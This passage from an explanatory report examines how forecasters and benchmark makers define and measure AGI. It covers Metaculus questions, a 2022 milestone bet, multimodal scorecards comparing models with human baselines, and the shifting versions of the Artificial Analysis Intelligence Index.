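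The detailed resolution conditions are another explanation. The limit on SAT exams, the "unified" clause and the Atari game can all delay resolution while models get better at everything else. One trader in Manifold's market bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 for this reason, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. These conditions explain why the weak median can stay years away even when models look very capable. They can explain the movement after August 2025 only if forecasters started to take them more seriously, because the same conditions were in place before.

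Another possibility is that nobody is running the tests. A developer gains little from teaching its best model a 1984 video game within 100 hours of play, and would have to train a special version to meet the SAT limit. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated news article, quotes Mollick as saying that the labs "could do the funniest thing right now," meaning beat the game. If he is right, the median partly reflects whether anyone will bother to run the tests. This explanation is plausible for the game, but a model might fail, and nobody will know until a lab tries.

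Some critics think forecasters ignore the criteria and answer the question's title, using their own idea of AGI. The August 2025 forecast gives this some support, because a 25 percent chance of arrival before January 9, 2026, is high for a question that required a lab to have its system play an old game under a time limit and to control how many SAT exams were in its training data. A few forecasters may have thought an existing system already qualified, but probably too few to explain the whole 25 percent.

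However, at least some forecasters must have been treating the two questions differently. If they had all answered from a general feeling about how close AGI was, the two medians should have tended to move together. Between the second half of 2025 and July 2026, the weak median moved about nine months later and the strong median about eight months earlier, narrowing the gap from about five and a half years to a little over four. The easier knowledge test may have brought the strong median forward, though most models that could pass the other three tests would probably have passed the old knowledge test too.

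These medians are therefore poor evidence about when AI will become as capable as a person, though they are better evidence about when an AI system will meet the questions' specific criteria, provided the forecasters have read them.

### The 2022 bet on seven milestones

Barnett learned more directly how hard it is to choose such a list. In April 2022, a LessWrong post claimed a more than 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu replied by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones they named would happen.

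The bet had two versions. The first had a deadline of January 1, 2026, and equal stakes, and Tomás B. took it for $500 a side. The second had a deadline of January 1, 2030, and required the other side to risk three dollars for every dollar from Barnett and Besiroglu. Nathan Helm-Burger took that one, putting up $1,500 against their $500.

The 2030 version of the bet was worth taking for Barnett and Besiroglu if their chance of winning was above 25 percent, and Barnett expected to lose. Critics pointed out that someone who believed the original 30 percent claim could turn the bet down without contradicting themselves, because accepting made sense only for a person who put the chance of two or more milestones above 75 percent. Others objected that money would be worth little to the winner if AI had become dangerous by then.

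Within a year, Barnett had come to think almost all of the milestones were badly chosen. The table gives his later view of each.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| More than 80 percent on every MMLU subject | Guessing gives 25 percent, so 80 does not show high competence |
| A training run of more than 10^30 calculations, or one on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Growth at the existing rate would easily reach this within about three and a half years |
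| More than 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80 percent of the problems need only routine methods |
| More than 80 percent on the competition-level problems in APPS | Incorrect programs can pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold may be less difficult than he had thought |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably at nearly human speed | He still thought that this one was a good choice |
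| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much farther than that in a lifetime |

The MATH benchmark was the first to change his mind. He had relied on descriptions of it as very difficult, with the best earlier system scoring only 6.9 percent. After another model made a large jump, he downloaded the problems and found that many were simple enough for existing mathematics software. The 6.9 percent had come from GPT-2, a small and already outdated language model. He concluded that the dataset was easier than he had believed, and moved his forecast for AGI forward by only a few years. But one of the people who had accepted the bet thought the jump showed that language models had always had more mathematical ability than anyone had measured.

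Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, and Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023. Both paid without waiting for proof that two milestones had occurred. When Barnett conceded, for example, GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, but that did not prove it had scored above 80 in all 57 subjects. Some readers thought a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might satisfy the billion-dollar condition, and Barnett had to explain that the condition concerned the cost of training one model. He conceded partly because he did not want to spend years on arguments like these, which the precise written conditions had not prevented.

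The bet's aggregation rule was much more lenient than the ones in the Metaculus questions. Any two of the seven milestones were enough, and different systems could reach them. Some milestones even allowed an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are combined. Barnett and Besiroglu could therefore lose without anyone having built a general system, and Barnett saw a "huge gap" between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy. He later gave his own forecasts under two definitions. For an AI that scored very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. For one that radically transformed the human condition, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. (The critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage later made a similar bet on a list of tasks.)

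### Barnett's stricter question

Barnett also came to think the definition in his 2020 question was out of date, and he wrote a new Metaculus question that he considered more thorough and clearer. The new question depends on a single Turing test, with no benchmarks or model car. He specified who takes part in the test and how to count the votes.

The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and the confederates, the human players whom the judges compare with the machine, must all be experts on current AI and how it fails, and they must all try to make the machine lose. The older questions left the judges' skill mostly to the organizers, but a judge who knows how current models fail is much more likely than a member of the public to ask a question that exposes the machine.

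The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 percent of the confederates. With five confederates, 20 percent is one person. If each judge names one player as the machine, the machine passes when at least half of the judges name a human.

This pass mark is low. A judge guessing at random among six players would identify the machine about 17 percent of the time. Under Barnett's rule, the machine could still pass if the judges identified it half the time, three times as often as by chance. The test is still strict because it is long and the people taking part are skilled.

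Other forecasters have adopted Barnett's criteria. Manifold's *AGI When?*, which supplies the date for a large countdown clock on that site, refers traders to his question for a suitable test. In another Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put the chance that his 2020 question is too weak at 76 percent. The market's creator will settle it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system that passes AGI, which is the kind of personal judgment the Metaculus questions were supposed to replace.

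The new question is also narrower, because the trial may use several media but only has to allow natural language. A machine could pass by typing for two hours, without processing any images or audio.

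## One model tested on text, images and sound

Applying the text, vision and audio definition literally means testing a single model on all three and comparing each score with a human one. None of the Metaculus questions requires exactly this. Some models accept all three kinds of input, but even in late 2026 their developers publish few of the scores needed for this comparison.

### Gato, one network for 604 tasks

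*A Generalist Agent* (2022), from the AI company DeepMind, described Gato, an early attempt to handle very different tasks with one network. Gato could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks and used the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training, for all of them.

DeepMind turned all of Gato's data into a single sequence of tokens, the small units that a language model reads. It split text into word fragments, each with its own number, and images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. Button presses in games were already whole numbers, and DeepMind rounded each movement of a robot's joints to one of 1,024 levels. A moment in an Atari game became a run of image squares followed by a button press, and a captioned photograph became a run of squares followed by words. Gato learned to predict what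 came next. Training scored it only on text and actions, so it learned to describe pictures but not to draw them.

Gato scored above 50 percent of the expert level on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, where 0 percent is the score of random play and 100 percent is the expert's score. The experts were mostly AI programs that DeepMind had trained for one task each, so the figure is weak evidence of human-level performance. In Atari, where a human comparison exists, Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 games. It had no audio input. Gato would meet a definition's requirement for a single system, but not its requirement for human-level scores.

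### One model or several behind one name

Google's Gemini models extend the same approach to sound and video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, code, images, audio and video among the data for the first stage of training. A network trained this way processes a recording alongside the words of a question, so it can in principle take the speaker's tone of voice into account when it answers.

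A product with a single chat window can appear to run on one model while routing each input to a different one. Its software sends a photograph to an image model and a recording to a speech recognizer, which writes a transcript for a text model. But a transcript leaves out tone, background noise and melody, so a routed product could do very well on speech recognition and still fail questions about whether the speaker was joking or what instrument was playing.

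A "single system" requirement should count a jointly trained model but not a product that routes requests to specialist models. Metaculus interprets its own "unified" requirement in much the same way.

Some designs are harder to classify. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the Gemini 2.5 models as a "mixture of experts," a network that sends each token to only some of its parts. This is still one model, because the parts are trained together and the network learns which to use. GPT-5, a product OpenAI released in August 2025, is a less clear case because it sent each request to either a fast model or a slower one. Both were general-purpose models, though, so a judge could test just one of them.

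That suggests a workable rule for outsiders who cannot inspect a system's design, which is to give every test to one named version of one model, with no other model helping. The rule also prevents confusion over brand names. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists separate Gemini models for live speech, transcription and image generation beside the flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. A transcription score from one of these separate models does not establish how well Argon would do.

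Joint training might also have a benefit that routing lacks. In *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* (Albergotti, 2025), Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, said there were signs of one modality improving another. This is only a company's impression of its own product, but if measurements confirmed it, that would be some evidence that a joint model is more than several specialists sharing a network.

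### Which flagships accept sound and video

OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, cannot take an audio test. Its developer page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text and images as inputs and marks audio and video as not supported. A tester could show Astra still frames from a video, but the test harness would then determine what the model sees. Audio has no such workaround, because another model would have to process the sound.

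Google's models accept more types of input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) says that the model takes text, audio, images and video. A robotics model built on Gemini 3.5 Flash takes the same inputs but answers only in text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). Text output is enough for most audio benchmarks, which test listening rather than speaking.

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on October 28, 2026, and gave it first to selected cybersecurity professionals (ETV Bharat, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model*, 2026). Carbon probably accepts sound and video, since its predecessors did, but Google DeepMind's results table contains no audio or video test for it. The table has two image tests, Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2, and gives no human score for either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has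 scores on both image tests but none for sound. Earlier Claude models took only text and images.

### Text

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote to be hard even for someone who can search the web. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs, who scored about 70 percent. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 96.0 percent for Astra, 95.3 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Each question is worth about half a point, so Astra and Gemini are about one question apart. The benchmark is saturated, and all three models score far above the human experts.

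ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, also has a human baseline. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that people solved about 60 percent of the puzzles on average. OpenAI reports a score of 95.0 percent for Astra.

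ARC-AGI-2 is a visual test for people, who see colored squares, but usually a text test for models, which receive the grids as rows of numbers. A definition that sorts benchmarks by modality therefore has to specify whether the human's input or the model's input determines the category.

Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, is unsuitable for this place in the scorecard because it has no measured human baseline. Its questions also come from so many fields that any one person would probably do badly. OpenAI reports that, with tools, Astra scores 57.2 percent on the exam and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0 percent.

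### College exams with pictures

MMMU has about 11,500 college-level questions, each with at least one image, such as a circuit diagram, a medical scan or a page of sheet music. *MMMU* (2023) reports human scores of 76.2 percent for the worst experts, 82.6 for the middle ones and 88.6 for the best. The "experts" were 90 college seniors, three for each of 30 subjects. They answered questions in their own subject and could consult textbooks but not the internet.

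The choice among these three scores makes a large difference. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, puts human experts at about 90 percent, which is close to the best group. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69.1 percent, about 21 points below that figure and 13.5 points below the middle group. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 84.2 percent for GPT-5, which is above the middle group but below the best.

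A model can answer some MMMU questions without seeing the picture. If a question asks which organ in the diagram produces insulin and offers the heart, lung, pancreas and kidney, anyone who knows some biology can ignore the diagram. When MMMU's developers gave GPT-4 only the words of the questions, it scored about 34 percent, compared with about 24 percent for guessing. The version of GPT-4 that could see the images scored 55.7 percent.

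*MMMU-Pro* (2024) describes a harder version meant to prevent such shortcuts. Its developers had four language models try each question ten times without the image, and dropped the questions that at least three of the models usually got right. They also raised the number of options from four to ten, which makes guessing less useful. In a separate condition, the model has to read the whole question from a screenshot or photograph. The overall score is the average of this condition and the ten-option condition. Models scored 17 to 27 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU.

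The estimated human score fell by only 1.8 points, from 82.6 to 80.8 for the middle-scoring experts. The developers considered a new human study too slow and expensive, so instead of having people take the new test, they estimated the score from the students' original answers. Their main argument was that the content and difficulty of the questions had not changed. This argument is reasonable for people who worked out their answers.

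Gemini 3 Pro scored 81 percent on MMMU-Pro, according to a Google figure reported in The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* in November 2025. That puts the model level with the middle experts. The test has 1,730 questions, so chance alone could move the score by almost two points either way. This year-old result is hard to update because neither OpenAI's score tables for Astra nor Google's for Gemini 4 include MMMU-Pro.

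The filter's effectiveness also depends on the models its developers used. A model from 2026 has far more knowledge than the four language models of 2024, and may be able to answer questions from their wording alone that those models could not. A judge could easily check this by giving each model the test with and without the images and reporting both scores.

Images can also make a model's answers worse. *Lost in Perception* (2026) compared models' results on the same physics problems with text alone and with the image added. On one set, five models from Google, Meta and Alibaba failed between 25 and 28 percent of the problems they had solved from text alone when they were also given the image. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model can solve a problem once and miss it on a second try. The models are also older ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

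### Simple perception

Models do much worse on some questions about images that require no special knowledge. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) collects 2,876 questions that an ordinary adult can answer by looking. The questions include how many eggs three trays can hold, which way a cartoon fox is looking, and which animal is hidden in a pattern of stripes.

Su and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from the text. They also removed any question that three annotators, working separately, did not all answer correctly, so the human score is 100 percent by construction. This makes it a demanding baseline. If an ordinary person had a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly, all three annotators would get it right 73 percent of the time, so the question would probably stay in even though a fourth person would miss it one time in ten.

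Of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra scored highest with 65.6 percent, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9 percent. A model got credit for a question if any of three tries was correct, so the scores are generous. Astra's average single-try accuracy could be anywhere from about 22 percent, if it answered each solved question correctly only once, to 65.6 percent, if it answered each one correctly all three times.

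Scores varied widely by skill. Astra solved 83.4 percent of the questions on fine visual differences but only 27.5 percent of those that required counting, and no other model did better at counting. One question asked how many rings in a picture had exactly the same color as a marked ring. The answer was 106, and Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. The annotators were allowed to zoom in.

In another question, the models had to copy the text from a jagged speech bubble in a comic. It read "cirto," but Astra and three other leading models answered "Grito" on every try, which is Spanish for "shout" and a predictable word for a jagged bubble. This is a different kind of text shortcut, because the models relied on their knowledge of language for a question that can be answered only by looking at the image.

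The gap between 65.6 and 100 is so wide partly because, after the human checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. SuperGLUE had similarly excluded tasks on which BERT did well. Su and colleagues warn that the scores don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Still, the annotators answered every remaining question, and Astra failed about a third of them three times in a row. Astra would not count as AGI under a definition that requires a model to match people on simple perception.

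*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) supports the view that seeing is a large part of the problem. It tested 24 models on 522 tasks that call for visual intuition, such as judging whether an object would fit through a gap, and sorted 8,573 failures by cause. In 53 percent of the failures, the model misperceived something visible, such as size or direction. In 41 percent, it failed to infer something the image did not show directly, and in only 5 percent was its logic faulty. Different models also tended to fail a task for the same reason, so combining several of them might not help much.

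### Video

Video-MMMU has 900 questions about 300 recorded lectures in subjects such as medicine and engineering. Some are about what the lecturer said or showed, and others require the viewer to apply the lecture's method to a new problem. Human experts scored 74.4 percent. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.6 percent in November 2025, a lead too large to be chance.

The result is better evidence of what the model already knows than of what it learns from the video, because a model that knows the method can solve the new problem without the lecture. Video-MMMU checked for this in early 2025 by giving people and models the same problems before and after the video. People gained about twice as much from watching as the best model tested, but the models were much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro. Repeating the check on a current model would show how much of its score comes from the video.

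### Sound

MMAU has 10,000 recordings of speech, music and other sounds, with a multiple-choice question about each. The questions cover, for example, how many people are speaking, what caused a noise or which chord comes next. People scored about 82 percent on a sample of the questions. The best audio model in *MMAU* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 53 percent.

Audio tests have shortcuts as well. MMAU reports that some models' scores hardly changed when random noise replaced the recordings, so those models had been answering mostly from the wording of the questions. In another experiment, language models that could not process audio did well when given written descriptions of the recordings. Those models were using real information from the sound, but another model had extracted it. A routed product could therefore do well on MMAU, so a judge has good reason to check which models the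 product uses.

*MMAU-Pro* (2025) introduced a harder version, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.2 percent in August 2025. Its 5,305 items cover 49 skills, including following long recordings, comparing several clips and judging where a sound comes from. Some answers are free text. According to *OScaR* (2026), a study of how to compress models' working memory, a small language model marks these from 1 to 5 for correctness, relevance, completeness and clarity. A wrong answer can therefore gain marks for being clear, which multiple-choice scoring does not allow.

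Machines passed people at speech recognition earlier than at any other audio skill. LibriSpeech, a widely used test, consists of recordings of people reading books aloud. In 2015, Baidu researchers found that paid online workers had a word error rate of 5.8 percent on its clearer recordings and 12.7 percent on the harder ones. In 2020, Facebook's speech model wav2vec 2.0 had error rates of 1.8 and 3.3 percent. But wav2vec 2.0 only processed speech, and the main results tables for Astra, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 contain no word error rates.

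### The scorecard

The table compares two models with people on seven of these tests. GPT-6 Astra has the strongest text scores, and Gemini 3 Pro has the most complete set of results for a model that accepts every kind of input. "None" means there is no score in either the developer's launch results or the work that introduced the benchmark. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except for LibriSpeech, where the figure is an error rate.

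| Test | Humans | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (text) | About 70 | 96.0 | 91.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (text for models) | About 60 | 95.0 | 45.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | 80.8, estimated | None | 81 |
| HumanSightBench (images) | 100, by selection | 65.6 | None |
| Video-MMMU (video) | 74.4 | No video input | 87.6 |
| MMAU (audio) | About 82 | No audio input | None |
| LibriSpeech, clearer recordings (audio) | 5.8 | No audio input | None |

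OpenAI measured Astra's text scores in September 2026, and Su and colleagues published its perception score in November. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from Google and date from November 2025. Gemini's ARC-AGI-2 score comes from Deep Think, a slower mode that uses more computation on each problem, so the setup isn't strictly the same as for the other scores.

Astra passes both text tests, fails the test of simple perception and cannot take the audio tests because OpenAI does not offer it with audio input. It would not be AGI under any rule that requires human-level scores in all three modalities. Its lack of audio scores is not evidence of how well a version with audio would do.

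Gemini 3 Pro passes GPQA Diamond and Video-MMMU, ties with the middle experts on MMMU-Pro and fails ARC-AGI-2. It is untested on the other three. A judge who left out ARC-AGI-2 because it tests puzzles rather than text would find no failures in Gemini 3 Pro's column, but also no audio score. The verdict would then depend entirely on tests for which Google has published no results. HumanSightBench could also change the verdict, since Su and colleagues tested eight models on it, none of them a Gemini or a Claude.

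Results for newer models don't fill the gaps. Google's results table for Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, includes none of these seven tests. Developers have moved on to harder benchmarks and to tests of practical work, such as coding and operating a computer. These are more useful to customers but often lack a human score. As of late 2026, no single model's published scores meet the definition, and the strongest candidates have been tested on too few of the benchmarks to show clearly that they fail it.

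An outside group could run most of the missing tests, since the benchmarks are public and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts every kind of input they use. LibriSpeech would be the least informative because a model trained on large amounts of web audio and text may well have learned both its recordings and the books read aloud in them. The recordings have been freely available since 2015, along with the text of the books.

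## Composite benchmark indexes and the choice of tests

Developers' scores are hard to compare partly because each developer chooses which tests to report. Artificial Analysis, an outside company, avoids this problem by giving every model the same tests and combining the results into one number, the Intelligence Index. A forecaster could define AGI as a certain score on the index, but Artificial Analysis released nine versions of it in 2026, and a model's score can differ by more than ten points between versions.

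### What the index measures

Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has four categories, each with a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for simulated business projects that last several weeks | 15 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Completes workflows in simulated business software | 5 |
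| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does technical work by typing commands | 10 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific research work by typing commands | 15 |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Solves hard physics problems | 10 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, or declines to guess | 15 |
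| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-level questions | 10 |

Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily text-based and in English. Images appear mainly in GDP.pdf and in some of the HLE-Diamond questions, and a model without vision can still take the GDP.pdf test by reading the text of the pages. None of the nine tests requires audio input. The company tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately, and those results don't affect the index. GPT-6 Astra could therefore tie for first place in September 2026 without accepting audio. For a definition based on text, vision and audio, the index covers text and a little of vision.

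Artificial Analysis has to convert all the test scores to the same scale before averaging them, and the conversion it chooses affects the result. AA-Briefcase, for example, produces an Elo rating, which rises when a model's work beats other models' work. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,700 becomes 60 percent and adds 9 points to the index. If it divided by 1,500 instead, the same rating would become 80 percent and add 12 points.

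Partial credit can make an even larger difference. On AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis gives a model credit for the share of objectives it completes in each workflow, but no credit for a workflow in which it breaks a rule. Astra scored 68.5 percent by this method, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6 percent of the workflows.

The index also has no human score for comparison. One of its earlier tests, GDPval-AA, had one. Models taking that test produce work such as spreadsheets and reports, and in June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) set its scale so that human performance equaled 1,000. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818, with other AI models as judges. In September Artificial Analysis tied the scale to a DeepSeek model instead, and in October it removed the test from the index. To find out whether a model matched people on the current index,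 a forecaster would have to pay people to take all nine tests, including business projects with thousands of files.

### Why GPT-6 Astra's score changed

Artificial Analysis released v4.2 and v4.3 of the index within a week of Astra's launch on September 3, 2026. The table compares scores on v4.3 with scores on v4.1.1, the version in use before the launch.

| Model | v4.1.1 | v4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
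| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) published the v4.1.1 scores of the four older models on September 1. Astra's score of 61 is less certain because it comes from a reader's description of a launch-day chart. Its score of 53 appears in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

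The models' scores fell within a week because Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests in its index, and most of the drop comes from two changes. Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Fable 5.1 scored 91.4 percent, with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which the model scored only 52.0 percent. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, on which Fable 5.1 scores about 94 percent, and added GDP.pdf, on which the model scored 26.2 percent.

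Fable 5.1 earned about 20 points from the old pair of tests, which had 22 percent of the weight, and about 8 from the new pair, which had 20 percent. This 12-point difference accounts for nearly all of the drop in its index score from 66 to 53, and the effects of the other changes roughly canceled out.

The order changed because the models have different strengths. Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on both new tests, with 59.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 33.2 percent on GDP.pdf. The company had also halved the weight of GDPval-AA, on which Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra went from a tie with Sol to a lead of 4 points on v4.2 and 6 points on v4.3. Because the models' scores fell by different amounts, no single correction can convert old scores into new ones.

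By late November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a third score, 57 on version 5 of the index at the highest of five effort settings. These settings control how much computation the model uses before it answers. At the lowest setting it scored 43. The effort setting can therefore affect a score more than the version of the index, and a definition of AGI would have to specify both.

Some of the scores also combine answers from more than one model. Anthropic's software passes certain requests, such as ones it flags as unsafe, from Fable 5 to an older Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 percent of the index's tasks, mostly science questions, when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers. That makes sense for a customer, who would receive the same answers, but it would break a rule that one named model must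 take every test without help.

### How tests become common and then obsolete

Artificial Analysis had ten tests in its index in January 2026, and by November none remained in its original form. It had dropped six or replaced them with different tests. The other four, Terminal-Bench, AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam, continued only as new versions or successors.

The usual reason for dropping a test was saturation. The January version, v4.0, removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives top scores of 90.1 percent on MMLU-Pro and 96.9 percent on AIME 2025, which had been in the index for only five months. The Decoder reported that the highest index score fell from 73 to 50 with the new tests. IFBench, a test of following instructions, was removed after ten months, and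 GPQA Diamond was removed after it, in September.

VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes the popular tests that v4.0 removed as staples of AI companies' marketing. They also cost little to grade. Every AIME answer is a whole number and every MMLU-Pro answer is a letter, so a short program can check both. An AA-Briefcase task can take a model up to 500 steps, and other AI models then have to judge the files it produces. The average cost of running Fable 5.1 on one task in the index rose from $3.76 on v4.1.1 to $7.63 on v4.3.

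A definition that refers to "common" benchmarks could mean these familiar, easy-to-run tests or the harder ones that specialists now prefer. A system could easily match people on the familiar tests and fail the newer ones.

### Faulty questions and faulty grading

A low score can also come from a mistake in the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected errors and ambiguities in the answer key of AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. It also raised the time limit on SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 60 seconds to 300 and graded the models again, because some correct programs had been marked as failures for running slowly.

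Many tests use a language model to check free-form answers against the official ones, and these graders can be wrong. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched three tests to a newer grading model and adopted a corrected version of another test. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but the score of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points, which is more than the gap between first and second place on v4.3.

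Errors of this size matter little when a system's score is far from the pass mark, but they can change the result when the score is close to it. Suppose a definition requires 95 percent on a test and 6 percent of the official answers are wrong. A system that answered every question correctly would score 94 percent and fail, while one that had memorized the wrong official answers would pass. The errors also affect human scores, so correcting a test means regrading the human answers.

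### Contamination and how testers guard against it

A system can memorize a test's answers if the test was in its training data. Developers can also tune a system to a test without training it on the questions, for example by keeping whichever version scores best on a popular benchmark. Both can raise the score more than they raise the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 problems similar in style and difficulty to those in GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They gave both sets to many models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores but could not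 explain the leading models' success.

An easier approach is to rephrase existing questions or change the names and numbers in them. This catches a model that has memorized "42" as the answer. It works less well on a model that learned the solution method from the original question, and the changes may accidentally make the question harder. Testers can check for that by giving both versions to people.

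Artificial Analysis uses private tests, whose questions or answers it doesn't publish. It doubled their share of the index to 40 percent in v4.2 and raised it to 45 percent in v4.3. Private tests are harder to game, but outsiders can't check them for the kinds of errors that the company found in AA-LCR and SciCode, and have to trust whoever keeps the questions. The questions may also leak, because a tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers to get the model's answers. A definition of AGI could reduce this risk by requiring that each private set be used only once.

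### Can any list of tasks stand for general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, argues that any general-purpose benchmark would leave out most of the world, however good its questions. The paper compares such benchmarks to a museum in the Sesame Street book that inspired its title. The museum supposedly contains everything in the world, but after walking through rooms of sorted objects, Grover reaches a door marked "Everything Else," which leads outside. People chose the items in a benchmark, like those in the museum, for particular reasons at a particular time and place.

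A test of French vocabulary measures knowledge of French words, and its designers can check whether it covers the common ones. Raji and colleagues argue that a test of "general ability" needs a similar account of what general ability includes and why the test's tasks represent it. They find that influential benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE lack such an account and often use tasks for which data was available. They recommend testing systems for specific purposes and studying their errors, rather than treating a high score as progress toward general intelligence.

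Fletcher and Khan (2026) similarly argue in *Pathways to AGI* that benchmarks mostly test well-specified problems, while people often show their intelligence when goals conflict and information is missing. They consider benchmark results necessary but insufficient evidence of AGI. Some of the index's newer tests, such as AA-Briefcase, reduce this gap by using large collections of realistic files. But the model still receives a defined task and cannot ask anyone a question while it works.

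The main problem with a list of tests is that there is no agreed collection of tasks to draw it from, not that the list is finite. A pollster can estimate the views of a whole country to within about three percentage points by asking 1,000 people chosen at random. Similarly, 1,000 randomly chosen tasks could give a good estimate of how a system does on all the tasks in a large collection. But nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, and benchmark designers often choose tasks because current models fail them. Adding more tasks chosen this way would make the score more precise but not more representative.

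A fixed list of tests can settle a forecasting question even if it does not represent general ability, because anyone can check whether one system has passed the four tests in a Metaculus question. This doesn't justify calling a system that passes "generally intelligent," which is the claim Raji and colleagues dispute. The result gives the date when a system passed those tests, and a forecaster would need other evidence to show that its abilities extend beyond them.

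### Freezing the tests or updating them

If a forecaster had asked in the summer of 2026 when a model would first score 60 on the Intelligence Index, the answer would have depended on whether the question named a version of the index. On September 1, five models had scores above 60. By September 9, when v4.3 was in use, the highest score was 53.

Artificial Analysis has good reason to keep updating its index, because its customers want to know which model to use, and a test on which every leading model scores 95 percent doesn't help them choose. Under a definition of AGI based on human-level scores, a system that scores 99 percent on a test where people score 85 percent has passed, even if several other systems have too. Saturation is therefore a much weaker reason for a forecaster to replace a test than for a company that ranks models.

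Freezing the list of tests in advance lets forecasters know what they are predicting and stops a judge from choosing tests after seeing the results. But developers also know the list and have years to train for it. The list may also turn out to be much too easy. For example, a forecaster who had chosen SuperGLUE as the test of AGI would have had to declare success by January 2021.

Using the best tests available at the time keeps the benchmark from becoming too easy, but it gives whoever chooses the tests a great deal of power over the verdict. If the judge keeps replacing tests that models master with ones they fail, no system will ever pass. Updating is fairer if the judge chooses new tests for what they measure, before seeing how models do on them, and gives the same tests to people.

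A compromise is to freeze each version of the index separately. A forecasting question could name one version and require someone to keep running it after newer ones appear. The question's rules could allow corrections to the answer key but no new tests, and set aside private questions for the final trial. Someone would still have to pay for that trial, possibly years after the version has lost its commercial value.

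## Google DeepMind's levels and the question of which humans to match

A fixed list of tests still needs a human score for comparison, and that score depends on which humans are tested. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed comparing a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. In 2026, a team that included some of the same people instead proposed a cross-section of adults with a secondary education. The choice of group can move the pass mark on a single test by more than 30 points.

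### Levels of performance

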